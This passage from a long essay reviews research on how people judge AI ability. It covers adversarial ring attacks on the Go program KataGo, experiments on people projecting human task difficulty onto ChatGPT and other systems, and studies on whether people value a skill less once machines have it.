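*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. One was KataGo's own defence, which was over a year of extra training on ring positions. A new attacker still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker won 91 per cent of games against the version from the end of 2023, at a lower level of search. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, which set up a heavy loss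 elsewhere on the board.

They also had an attacker and a defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender almost always beat the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, then beat it in 81 per cent of games with yet another ring. Finally, the team replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different design, in case the old one was poor at recognising rings. The new program played at professional level but had the same weakness.

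That leaves training as the most likely cause. A program that only plays copies of itself rarely meets an opponent who builds rings around it, so it can learn a rule for judging whether a group is safe that works in nearly every game but fails badly on rings. The rings differ between attacks in size, position and the stones inside them. People hardly notice these differences and defend against all the rings in the same way, but the programs had to learn them almost case by case.

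This is the problem with inferring understanding from a winning record. A person who could beat every professional would certainly know when a surrounded group was in danger, because people learn that in their first weeks and build on it. KataGo's victories are evidence that it judges well in the kinds of positions that come up when strong players play normally, but not that it has the same concept of danger. Nobody tested the original AlphaGo for this weakness, and its games against Lee could not have revealed it because he was trying to play good Go.

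KataGo still lost to new rings after encountering thousands of them, whereas a human professional who lost a ring once would look out for rings of every shape. No human champion has had to face an opponent who practised on a frozen copy of his mind, and such an opponent might well find human blind spots too. The test was therefore arguably unfair in how it found the weakness, but that doesn't explain why the weakness lasted.

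KataGo still plays better than any human in almost every position that arises in ordinary games, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that it understands nothing about Go. A person who overlooked the capture of a huge ring would be a beginner and would play badly everywhere else. Someone who calls KataGo stupid because of the ring is judging it by what the mistake would mean if made by a person, just as Lee's admirers judged AlphaGo by what its wins would have meant if achieved by a person.

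## Experiments on how people predict what a machine can do

People who call KataGo stupid are applying a rule that works well for humans, that anyone who fails at something easy is probably not much good at harder things. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) modelled this rule mathematically and tested whether people apply it to machines. Their experiments are better evidence of human projection than any reaction to a chess match, because the researchers measured how hard each task was for people and for the machine, and paid participants for accurate predictions.

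### Why an easy failure counts for so much

In the model, each person or machine has one level of ability and each task has one level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and that passing a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than passing an easy one. The organisers of international school tests use formulas of this kind to estimate how good pupils are. (The paper prints its formal condition for failures with the inequality reversed, but its predictions need the version given here.)

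Suppose a machine is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong machines pass 95 per cent of easy tasks and 50 per cent of hard ones, while weak machines pass 70 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones. If the machine fails an easy task, the chance that it is strong drops to 5 / (5 + 30), or 14 per cent, because strong machines fail 5 per cent of easy tasks and weak machines fail 30 per cent. If it fails a hard task, the chance drops only to 50 / (50 + 90), or 36 per cent.

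Now suppose that how hard a task is for people has no effect on whether the machine passes it. A strong machine passes 80 per cent of all tasks and a weak one passes 50 per cent. After any one failure, the chance that the machine is strong is then 29 per cent, however hard the task is for people.

| What the machine does | Chance it is strong, if human difficulty matters to it | Chance it is strong, if not |
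|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy task | 14% | 29% |
| Fails a hard task | 36% | 29% |
| Passes an easy task | 58% | 62% |
| Passes a hard task | 83% | 62% |

Someone who applies the middle column to a machine that belongs in the last column will judge its failures on easy tasks too harshly and be too impressed by its successes on hard ones.

Few people know how hard a task is for a machine, so the model has them estimate it as

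λ × (human difficulty) + (1 − λ) × (machine difficulty)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. If 80 per cent of people fail a problem and the machine fails it 20 per cent of the time, someone with λ = 0.5 will expect the machine to fail half the time. Dreyfuss and Raux derive λ from two quantities, as s² / (s² + h²). Here s is how unreliable a person's information about the machine is, and h is how far they think machine difficulty might stray from human difficulty. A person who knows little about a machine, and has no particular reason to think it unlike people, should therefore project a lot. On this account projection can be a sensible guess that happens to be wrong.

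### School mathematics and ChatGPT

Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test, ranging from fourth-grade to high-school level. They measured each problem's difficulty for humans as the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave each problem once to ChatGPT 3.5, a chatbot built on a large language model (a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next).

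ChatGPT got 82 per cent of the problems right, compared with 67 per cent for the average person. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly every adult could do. How hard people found a problem accounted for only 0.2 per cent of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

Another 911 participants then predicted ChatGPT's answers, and 222 predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried ten problems and gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT or the person had got each one right. The instructions never mentioned difficulty, and nobody predicting ChatGPT's answers heard anything about human test-takers.

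On average the predictions were good. Participants expected ChatGPT to get 80 per cent of the problems right and a person 64 per cent. But they were wrong about which problems ChatGPT would fail. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of people failing a problem, predictions fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT (slopes of −0.65 and −0.32). ChatGPT's actual success rate fell by about 1 point (a slope of about −0.1), with a margin of error that includes zero. ChatGPT may have done slightly worse on harder problems, but probably not by as much as participants expected. They gave it about a 90 per cent chance on the easiest problems and 65 per cent on the hardest, so they overrated it on the easy ones and underrated it on the hard ones.

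The slope for ChatGPT was half the slope for people, which might mean that participants projected only partly. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that participants also thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the slope for people was −0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT. This is some evidence for their explanation, but participants who give high answers to everything have little room to vary them, so their slope would be fairly flat anyway.

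In a further test, participants predicted ChatGPT's result on a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and predicted again. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that a success raised predictions by roughly 13 points more if the solved problem was one of the hardest rather than one of the easiest, and that a failure lowered them by roughly 5 points more if the failed problem was easy.

The effect for failures is smaller than the effect for successes, but it is better evidence for the model. Participants always had to predict performance on a hard problem, so they may have learned more from a hard success than an easy one just because the two problems were similar. Similarity cannot explain why they learned more from easy failures than hard ones, since an easy problem is less like the one they had to predict.

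### Sixty rounds of delegation

People might stop projecting once they have seen more than one result from a machine. To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants delegate 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and showed them after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78 per cent of the half with a blue border and 23 per cent of the half with a green border. The AI solved 66 per cent of each. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each colour.

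The best choice was to use people for blue and the AI for green, which would get 14.4 of the 20 right on average. Using the AI for everything would get 13.2, and using people for everything would get 10.1.

According to the theory, someone who projects fully can never settle on the best choice. A decision is stable (a Berk-Nash equilibrium) if it looks best under the belief about the AI's ability that most closely fits the decision's results. Suppose someone uses the AI only for green problems and sees it get 66 per cent right where people get 23. They conclude that the AI is much abler than people. By the logistic formula common in school testing, an AI that good should get about 96 per cent of the blue problems right, so they hand those over too. When it gets only 66 per cent of them right, they lower their opinion of it, but the ability that best fits all the results is still above the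 human level. They attribute the poor blue results to bad luck and keep using the AI for both kinds of problem. Never using the AI is also stable, because the person sees no results that could change their mind.

To vary the amount of projection, the experimenters changed how human the AI seemed. Some participants were given "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its sample answers. Others were given a "black box", which the instructions described without reference to humans. With Morgan, 34 per cent of participants chose the AI for everything, compared with 15 per cent with the black box. Fewer participants made the best choice with Morgan (55 per cent) than with the black box (73 per cent).

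Even with Morgan, most people made the choice that full projection rules out. The others may have had a reason other than projection. A participant who divided the 30 blue problems evenly would see people succeed about 12 times out of 15 and the AI about 10 times. By chance, the AI would do at least as well as people for roughly three in ten such participants. Some participants would therefore have chosen the AI for everything without projecting, so the evidence for projection is the difference between the results for Morgan and for the black box.

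That difference comes from only 117 people, the second group to take part. Raux (2024), in *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, had registered the predictions in advance, with a planned sample of 300 to 320. Raux predicted that when the AI was a black box, fewer people would choose it for everything and more would make the best choice. In that first group, only the first prediction held. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants had misjudged which colour was harder for people. They ran the experiment again with the colours labelled "grade school" and "high school", and the difference appeared, but it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Their explanation is plausible, since people have to notice a difficulty before they can project it onto the AI. Still, the effect of framing on using the AI for everything is much better established than its effect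 on choosing well.

Dreyfuss and Raux also worked out how full projection would affect adoption as a technology improved. People would at first adopt it too slowly, because its failures at easy tasks would put them off. Once it became good enough for them to adopt, they would use it even for tasks it was still bad at. If that is right, projection could make people underrate AI for years and then overrate it, but this part of the theory remains untested.

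### A chatbot that answers the wrong question

The last of the three experiments was about strange mistakes rather than difficulty. The parenting website ParentData has a chatbot called Dewey, which matches each question to an answer in a collection that people have checked. When it goes wrong, it gives a sound answer to a different question. If asked which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

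Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real conversations like this, in which other parents had rated the two answers equally useless but one misunderstanding much more reasonable than the other. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two bad ones. Half the parents saw bad answers of the reasonable kind, and the other half saw the unreasonable kind.

Trust fell after both kinds of mistake, but the fall was 75 per cent larger after the unreasonable ones. When offered a link to either Dewey or a list of articles, 49 per cent of the parents who had seen reasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 39 per cent of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 per cent of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3 per cent of the second (about 6) used it. These numbers are small, so the result for later use is fragile.

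It is less clear that these parents were wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that Dewey's answers are mostly very useful, so its odd mistakes do not mean it is bad overall. But the parents didn't know that, and the experiment involved only one chatbot. To show that odd mistakes are uninformative, researchers would have to compare many chatbots and find that those making such mistakes are no worse than the rest. Raux told Zaino (2025), in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, that developers may want to train a chatbot to avoid the mistakes that damage trust most, instead of just maximising how often it is right.

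### An old model

ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, and even in early 2025 Dreyfuss and Raux did not present its results as typical of the best systems. They showed that people predicted a machine's performance from how hard the problems were for humans, and a newer machine would not change that finding. But the predictions were inaccurate only because ChatGPT 3.5 failed easy and hard problems about equally often. If newer systems follow human difficulty more closely, the same habit would produce better predictions. People's expectations may also have changed since December 2023, when the participants made their predictions and ChatGPT was about a year old.

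*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) is the closest thing to a repeat with a newer model, GPT-4o, but it tested predictions about choices rather than difficulty. Participants predicted GPT-4o's average choice when it acted on behalf of a human user. Their predictions were substantially closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. So people also projected human behaviour onto a later model, though expecting a machine to choose as people do is a different mistake from expecting it to find the same tasks hard.

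Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a user who knows very little about a machine can reasonably start from what people find hard, so they do not call projection an error. Learning about each task separately is more accurate in the end, but so slow that people might miss out on a useful tool. This defence is convincing for a first guess but weaker for someone who has already seen plenty of evidence that the guess is wrong, which is why the delegation experiment matters despite its small sample.

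### Which skills people connect

Those problems all came from mathematics, where it makes sense to think of a single ability. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) used questions from 79 tasks, in subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements.

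For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used it to choose more of the questions. It became fairly good at this, so people's inferences follow regular patterns. For example, it predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would make people doubt a model's knowledge of metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom wouldn't change their estimate of its arithmetic.

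Some of these patterns look very like the ability model. People are unlikely to change their view of how a language model would do on a complex chemistry question after it gets a basic question about colour right, but are more likely to after it gets the colour question wrong. Across random pairs of questions, the predicted chance that people would revise their estimate was 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

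Vafa and colleagues measured how often people changed their minds, while Dreyfuss and Raux measured how much a task's difficulty affected the size of the change, and found that difficulty mattered more after successes than after failures. Both results can be true, because a failure could change more minds than a success even if people cared less about how hard the failed task was.

The clearer disagreement is over how far to generalise from a single result. Kasparov expected chess skill to come with literature and history, but these participants mostly did not treat success in one subject as evidence of ability in unrelated ones. This is a point in favour of their judgement, and it suggests that a win at Go would not by itself convince most people that a machine understands law. However, the study showed participants nothing as striking as the defeat of a champion.

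People still made wrong predictions about tasks that seemed related. Those who saw a model work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it couldn't. Others saw it keep track of which position each player held in a football team, but it then failed an almost identical problem. Researchers can make the same mistake. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that someone who sees a model define "metaphor" correctly will expect it to recognise metaphors, as a person who knew the definition would, but models often fail such follow-up tests.

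In Dreyfuss and Raux's data, predictions about ChatGPT correlated with its actual results, though much less than predictions about people did. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that our intuitions about how AI generalises from task to task are "dramatically off the mark", which is too strong as a description of the experiments.

Vafa and colleagues also reported that larger models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences. They scored eight language models on how well each model's results matched people's expectations. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. When the scoring assumed a user who relies on a model only if at least 99 per cent sure its answer is right, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and the small model Alpaca scored best, at 0.392. The researchers conclude that large models can give people false confidence.

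This result calls for caution because the expectations in it came from the small language model trained on people's earlier answers, rather than from people who had watched GPT-4. At the 99 per cent setting, the score also depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong, and GPT-4 gets no credit for giving fewer wrong answers. People trust a model more when it is usually right, so they will tend to be overconfident when it is wrong. The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is also small. The finding is a fair warning to anyone who checks a model on one question and then relies on it for another, but it does not show that people would be better off using Alpaca.

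### Errors on easy and hard diagrams

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran what looks like the best test of whether failures on easy tasks put people off. They showed 577 American adults a simulated AI tool attempting ten diagrams, from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork. For each participant, the tool made one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex.

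Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. The best strategy under these rules is to bid what the chance is worth, so someone who expects the tool to succeed half the time should bid about 25 cents.

More errors lowered the bids, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the failed diagrams made no significant difference, with average bids of 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones. The researchers had expected difficulty to have a clear effect, partly because an earlier experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues had found that people thought a program less accurate when it failed tasks described as "easy".

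The ability model predicts something close to this result, even though the result seems to contradict Dreyfuss and Raux. Every participant saw all ten diagrams, so those who saw the tool fail the easy ones also saw it succeed at the hard ones. In the worked example above, a machine that fails the easy task and passes the hard one has a 45 per cent chance of being strong, and one that does the reverse has a 43 per cent chance. The effects of the easy failure and the hard success nearly cancel out. In the simplest logistic version of the model they cancel exactly, and only the total number of errors matters. Dreyfuss and Raux avoided this problem by showing each participant a single result.

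Anthis and colleagues explain their result differently. In both groups the errors followed a pattern that was easy to see, so participants could learn where the tool would fail, even if a person would have failed elsewhere. They compare it to a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know what to expect. People would struggle with a 12-digit multiplication themselves but don't expect a calculator to, so experience can evidently stop them from projecting their own difficulties onto a machine. To test whether the visible pattern explains their result, the researchers propose repeating the experiment with errors that are harder to predict.

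Two results gave some evidence that difficulty mattered after all. Participants rated AI in general before and after the experiment, on statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity", and the ratings fell more among those who had seen easy failures. This effect is weak, reaching significance (p = 0.036) only in a test that looks for a difference in the expected direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.07. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures also bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. This exploratory result needs repeating, but it would fit the idea that people project less as they learn more about AI.

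### People missed beside the railway

Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed 33 participants sequences of images in which an AI was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway line. Müller had in fact placed the highlights by hand so that she could control the mistakes. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

Participants gave the AI an average rating of 95.0 when it detected everyone. The average fell to 66.2 when it missed somebody who was far away or partly hidden, and to 53.9 when it missed somebody in plain sight. So people marked the AI down more for failures that a person would not have made, but most of the penalty was for missing anyone at all.

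Even this difference of 12 points may not be due to projection. People who are hard to see are often far away, which leaves the train more time to brake. They also tended to appear early in a sequence and then get larger, so the AI seemed slow to detect them. When it missed someone obvious, it often seemed to have lost a person it had already detected. Müller raises both possibilities and could not rule them out.

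Danger had a much larger effect than visibility. When the person was hard to see, participants rated a miss at 36.3 if the person was on the track close to the train, and at 81.9 if the person was far away and clear of the track. Two further experiments with new participants gave nearly the same pattern. The instructions had said plainly that the AI could not assess danger and that its only job was to detect people. Participants still judged it partly on how much danger the person was in, much as they would blame a human for overlooking the one pedestrian about to be hit.

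Müller's participants did not rate the AI higher for difficult detections. They gave it about 95 whether it had found one person or more than eight. Dreyfuss and Raux, by contrast, had found that difficulty mattered more after a success than after a failure. The rating scale may explain the conflict. Müller's participants seem to have started from full marks and subtracted points for mistakes, which left no room to reward exceptional performance. In written comments, some did praise the AI for spotting people they could not yet see themselves. Müller suggests that future tests use a scale with zero in the middle, which would show whether people give higher ratings for difficult successes when the scale leaves room for them.

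### Expecting success and admiring it

These experiments measured what people expected the machine to do, how far they trusted it, what they would pay to use it and how well they thought it had done a job. They did not measure whether participants admired the machine or thought it intelligent. People can rate a machine highly on all the measures used without admiring it, as they do with calculators. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, 43 per cent of the predictions about ChatGPT were exactly 100 per cent, but it is not known whether the participants who made them thought its answers remarkable or took them for granted.

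Projection could still lead to admiration through surprise. People who expect a machine to struggle where they would should be more surprised when it solves a hard problem than an easy one, and they may admire what surprises them. That would fit the reactions to Deep Blue and AlphaGo, and also the indifference to calculators, which stopped surprising people long ago. To test this, researchers would need to record what people expect of a machine, show them the result, and then ask how impressed they are.

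## Experiments on whether people value a skill less once machines have it

Once a machine's success stops surprising people, they may also start to think less of the skill. The AI effect, in its popular form, is the complaint that this keeps happening. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI, that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple informal problem, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". The roboticist Rodney Brooks told *Wired* in 2002 that "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical", and people call it just a computation. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler said that "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". (People usually quote him as saying that *AI* is whatever hasn't been done yet, which he called a misquotation.)

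The complaint combines the claims that people value a skill less once a machine has it, that they redefine intelligence to exclude it, and that learning how the machine works takes away the wonder. Tesler's remark is about the definition and Brooks's is about the wonder. McCorduck's critics may not have changed their minds, since they could have believed all along that a checkers program doesn't think.

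Any of these claims could be true without the others. A parent might stop treating long multiplication as a sign of intelligence but still want a child to learn it. A chess fan might learn exactly how Deep Blue worked and lose interest in it, but still believe that chess takes great intelligence in a person.

### Turing and Weizenbaum on explained machines

Alan Turing wrote in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, that whether we regard something as intelligent is determined "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. Two people could therefore disagree about the same machine, with one seeing less intelligence in it because they had found out the rules it followed. Turing added that people also see little intelligence in behaviour that seems to have no plan. On his account, a machine seems most intelligent when its behaviour seems planned but people can't predict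 it.

Joseph Weizenbaum made a similar point in 1966, when he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what a person typed and turned the sentence into a question or a prompt. Weizenbaum wrote that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". The observer, he said, thinks "I could have written that" and starts to see the program as a curiosity rather than as intelligent. He then opened ELIZA to the same reassessment by explaining how it worked.

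Explaining the program did not change everyone's reaction to it. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. She knew it was only a program but may not have known its rules, so the story doesn't refute him. Both men were describing what they had noticed in the people around them, and neither compared people who had heard the explanation with people who had not.

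### An article about AI and an article about trees

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin ran the best-known experiments on how news of AI changes what people value. They called their result the AI effect, a name also used for a different, popular claim. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they got the idea when AlphaGo was beating the top Go players. Santoro said that people who discussed the news seemed defensive and kept turning to what AI still couldn't do.

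He and Monin listed 20 human attributes, ten of which they expected people to see as shared with AI. These included intellectual abilities such as calculation, logic, language and prediction, and simpler ones such as recognising a face or hearing a sound. The other ten were distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, holding beliefs and feeling love. In a first survey, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each. They rated humans higher on all 20, apparently even on computation, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

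About 800 other people then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Further experiments tested whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and whether the effect came from reading about something non-human in human terms. In another experiment, telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce the effect. The five studies had 5,111 participants in total.

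Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the shared attributes, but readers of the AI article rated logic, memory and language as no less essential than other people did. The researchers confirm this result in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP).

A skill can still fall in rank this way. Suppose people rate logic and love at 5.5 out of 7 each, and after reading the article they rate love at 5.8. Logic is now second, though people value it as much as before. But the popular claim is that people belittle whatever machines can do, and these participants did not.

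This result is weak evidence against devaluation because the participants already knew that computers could calculate when they read the article. If learning this lowered their opinion of calculation, it would have done so years earlier. The historical demotion of calculation also took more than a century. Participants in the first survey thought humans were still ahead on the shared attributes. People might devalue a skill only when they believe a machine has overtaken them, which this experiment didn't test.

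Santoro and Monin's study also didn't test the other two parts of the popular claim. Participants answered a question about what is essential to being human, and someone could reasonably think that love is essential to being human and logic to being intelligent. The control group read about trees rather than about AI with its methods left unexplained, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of understanding a machine. In their summary, Santoro and Monin compare their finding to the way pocket calculators made "mental algebra irrelevant to demonstrating true intelligence". That may be historically accurate, but it is a claim about the definition of intelligence, which they did not measure.

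### Later experiments, and one from before

Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT became popular, but other teams have found a similar rise in the importance people give to distinctively human traits. In *Unity without uniformity*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2025) reminded people of generative AI, which produces text and images, and those people then put more weight on the mental abilities they thought separated humans from it. The effect was stronger among people with a more human-centred view of the world.

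In the earlier paper *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) found in a preliminary study that a human Go champion's defeat by AI threatened people's sense of humans as rational and refined. In the main experiments, people prompted to compare humans with machines were more likely to treat emotional responsiveness as uniquely human, or as something humans do better. The researchers explain this with social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group by contrast with others. A group that loses one contest can protect its self-image by valuing a different one more.

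The clearest evidence that people also downgrade what machines can do comes from *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Some participants read that robots such as ChatGPT now had a remarkable capacity to think and act, others read that this capacity was still low, and a third group read nothing. Participants then rated abilities such as planning, communication and thought from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 among those who had read that robots were capable and 5.01 in the group that read nothing. The difference was 0.46 standard deviations, or just under half the typical spread of people's answers.

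This seems to contradict Santoro and Monin, but the scale makes it hard to tell. Someone who has just learned that robots plan well may decide that planning is essential for robots too, and so answer closer to the middle without valuing planning in people any less. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans, which tests devaluation better.

Reading what a chatbot writes may affect people differently from reading about AI. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, had participants rate themselves before and after seeing a language model's responses. Afterwards they rated their own capacities to act and to feel more highly, but thought both less unique to humans. Participants in the other experiments had treated feeling as something that still set humans apart from machines. A chatbot's answers can sound emotional, so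 reading them may have made people less sure that machines couldn't have feelings.

Concern about their jobs gives people a practical reason to value a skill less. Monica Gamez-Djokic, Adam Waytz and Maryam Kouchaki ran nine studies with 2,320 participants. According to the abstract, reprinted by Lewis (2025) in *Great Work*, people who felt that automation threatened their careers prioritised creative skills over technical and social ones. Competition from foreign workers did not have this effect. In PsyPost's *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding*, Gamez-Djokic said that people "don't simply value whatever they think AI can't do", because they didn't favour social skills in the same way. They seemed to choose creativity because they expected it to be useful alongside AI.

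That is a sensible way to choose a career, and it need not involve any change in what people admire. An accountant can advise a daughter against accountancy and still be proud of being good at it. "Creative" is also a loose category. Gamez-Djokic's examples of creative skills in Hobson's *Is AI Prompting a Creative Renaissance?* include problem-solving, which people once thought chess tested.

### Effort

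People may also give machines little credit because they seem to make no effort. In 2004 the psychologist Justin Kruger and three colleagues tested whether people use effort as a guide to quality, a habit they called the effort heuristic. Participants read a poem and were told that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Those told 18 hours thought the poem was better and worth more money. In a second experiment, people tended to prefer whichever of two paintings they believed had taken longer. A third experiment used pictures of arms and armour, and effort made more difference when a poor picture made the quality hard to see. Ignazio Ziano and colleagues repeated the first two experiments for a 2023 paper and got mixed results, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

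Judging people's work by how long it took makes some sense, since work that took longer is often better. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* quotes the painter James Whistler, who disagreed and said that an artist is paid not "for his labor but for his vision". But a machine can do in a second what takes a person a week, so anyone who uses time as a guide will rate the machine's work too low.

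This fits people's indifference to calculators quite well. It fits their reaction to Deep Blue badly if effort means the amount of work done, because Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and critics held that against it as "brute force". People seem to give credit for effort only when it puts a strain on someone. A grandmaster who thinks for 20 minutes gets tired and may run short of time, while Deep Blue did not tire during a game.

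*Humans as Creativity Gatekeepers* (Magni, Park and Chao, 2023) reports four experiments with 2,039 participants. People sometimes rated a product as less creative when they believed an AI had made it. They consistently thought the AI had put in less effort, and this belief accounted for the lower ratings where they occurred.

### The same work with two labels

To test for bias, many researchers have shown everyone the same work and changed only whether it was credited to a person or a machine. Comparing a typical machine poem with a typical human one cannot show bias, because the human poem may be better.

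*When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) reports one of the largest of these experiments, with 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands from nationally representative panels. Participants rated three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Half were told that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and the other half that AI-powered marketing software had.

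The AI label lowered the ratings for creativity and persuasiveness by about 0.09 points on a five-point scale, or 0.11 standard deviations, a very small difference that was not statistically significant among the Americans alone. It lowered participants' trust in the maker's ability to write a good slogan much more, by about 0.38 points, or 0.37 standard deviations. This loss of trust matters for judging AI progress because observers need to estimate the maker's ability.

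Participants could also offer a slogan of their own. About a quarter did, but the share was 3.4 percentage points lower among those shown the AI label, a relative fall of 13 per cent. This result is closer to the popular claim than the ratings are, since people may have thought human slogans less worth writing once software could write them. But they may also have been less inclined to help a campaign that used software. Nearly all of the fall came from the Dutch participants, though the researchers could not rule out that the effect was the same in both countries.

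Experiments with art have mostly found larger effects. Nikolova and colleagues describe two experiments by Bellaiche and others, each with about 150 people, who rated AI-generated paintings as more beautiful and worth more money when the label credited a human. In four experiments by Millet and others, on music, paintings and posters, people felt less awe at a work when they believed AI had made it. The bias was stronger among those who thought only humans can be creative. Petrova (2026), in *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*, reports newer experiments in which people who felt less awe also felt less empathy for the subjects of the pictures.

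An AI label seems to affect what people say about a work more than what they do. Abel and Johnson gave 654 Americans a short story by the language model GPT-4, labelled as either human or AI work. Those who believed that ChatGPT had written it rated it as less authentic, less creative and worse as literature, but they spent just as long reading it and would pay just as much to read the ending. People may think they should rate a machine's writing lower even when they want to keep reading it.

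*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to reasoning. Participants read two unlabelled argumentative texts on the same topic, one by an AI and one by a person, and rated their logic. About nine in ten correctly guessed which was the AI's. Participants who had received no instruction in logic rated the human text higher on average, by 4.20 to 3.56. The gap was smaller among those who had received instruction, at 3.78 to 3.46.

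Participants who preferred the AI's text praised its clear reasoning and the studies it cited, which the AI had invented. Those who preferred the human text complained that the AI's contained hardly any reasoning. Cun and colleagues conclude that people's existing opinions of AI shaped their ratings. That is plausible, but the study used only one text of each kind, so the AI's may simply have been worse. Participants also gave their opinion of AI writing after rating the texts, so a disappointing text could instead have lowered their opinion of AI.

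### Does knowing the method remove the wonder?

No published experiment seems to have tested Weizenbaum's claim directly, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could show all participants the same game, then explain minimax or the value network to half of them and something else, such as the history of the game, to the other half. The two explanations would need to be equally long, in case long explanations bore people and affect their ratings. All participants would then rate how impressive and how intelligent the program was.

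The nearest evidence comes from comparing people who already know different amounts about AI. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) that people who knew less about AI were generally keener to use it. They were also more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need human qualities. This is what Turing and Weizenbaum would have predicted. But people who know a lot about AI also differ in education and have usually used it more, so familiarity could explain why they are less likely to feel awe just as well as understanding could.

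Describing the machine does not seem to be enough to change people's judgement. In an experiment on creative writing with about 1,800 participants, researchers gave some readers factual information about the AI that had supposedly written a passage, but the AI label still lowered readers' opinion of the passage by about the same amount. The information did not include a step-by-step account of how the AI produced the words.

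### From slogans to sums and chess moves

Whether one slogan is more creative than another can't be proved, but anyone can check that 47 × 86 is 4,042. Kruger's experiment with blurry pictures suggests that effort matters most when quality is hard to judge, and Nikolova and colleagues cite earlier work in which people distrusted algorithms most for subjective tasks. Labelling a sum as AI-generated should therefore have little effect on people's opinion of it. The label might even improve their opinion, since most people would trust a calculator's answer over a stranger's.

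Games are harder to classify. The result is as clear as a sum, but most spectators can't tell a brilliant move from a bad one and have to rely on what they know about the player. A label could therefore greatly change their opinion of a move without changing their opinion of the result. If people react to games as they did to the slogans, they would accept that the machine had won but still doubt its ability, perhaps by calling the win mere calculation. But this extrapolates from marketing to chess, and the experiment has yet to be done.

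The labelling experiments are also limited because they compare a human and a machine at one point in time, when the machine already has the skill. The popular claim is that people value a skill less once machines have it. Testing this would require measuring how much people value the skill in humans before and after they learn that a machine can do it.

### Why people still admire human champions

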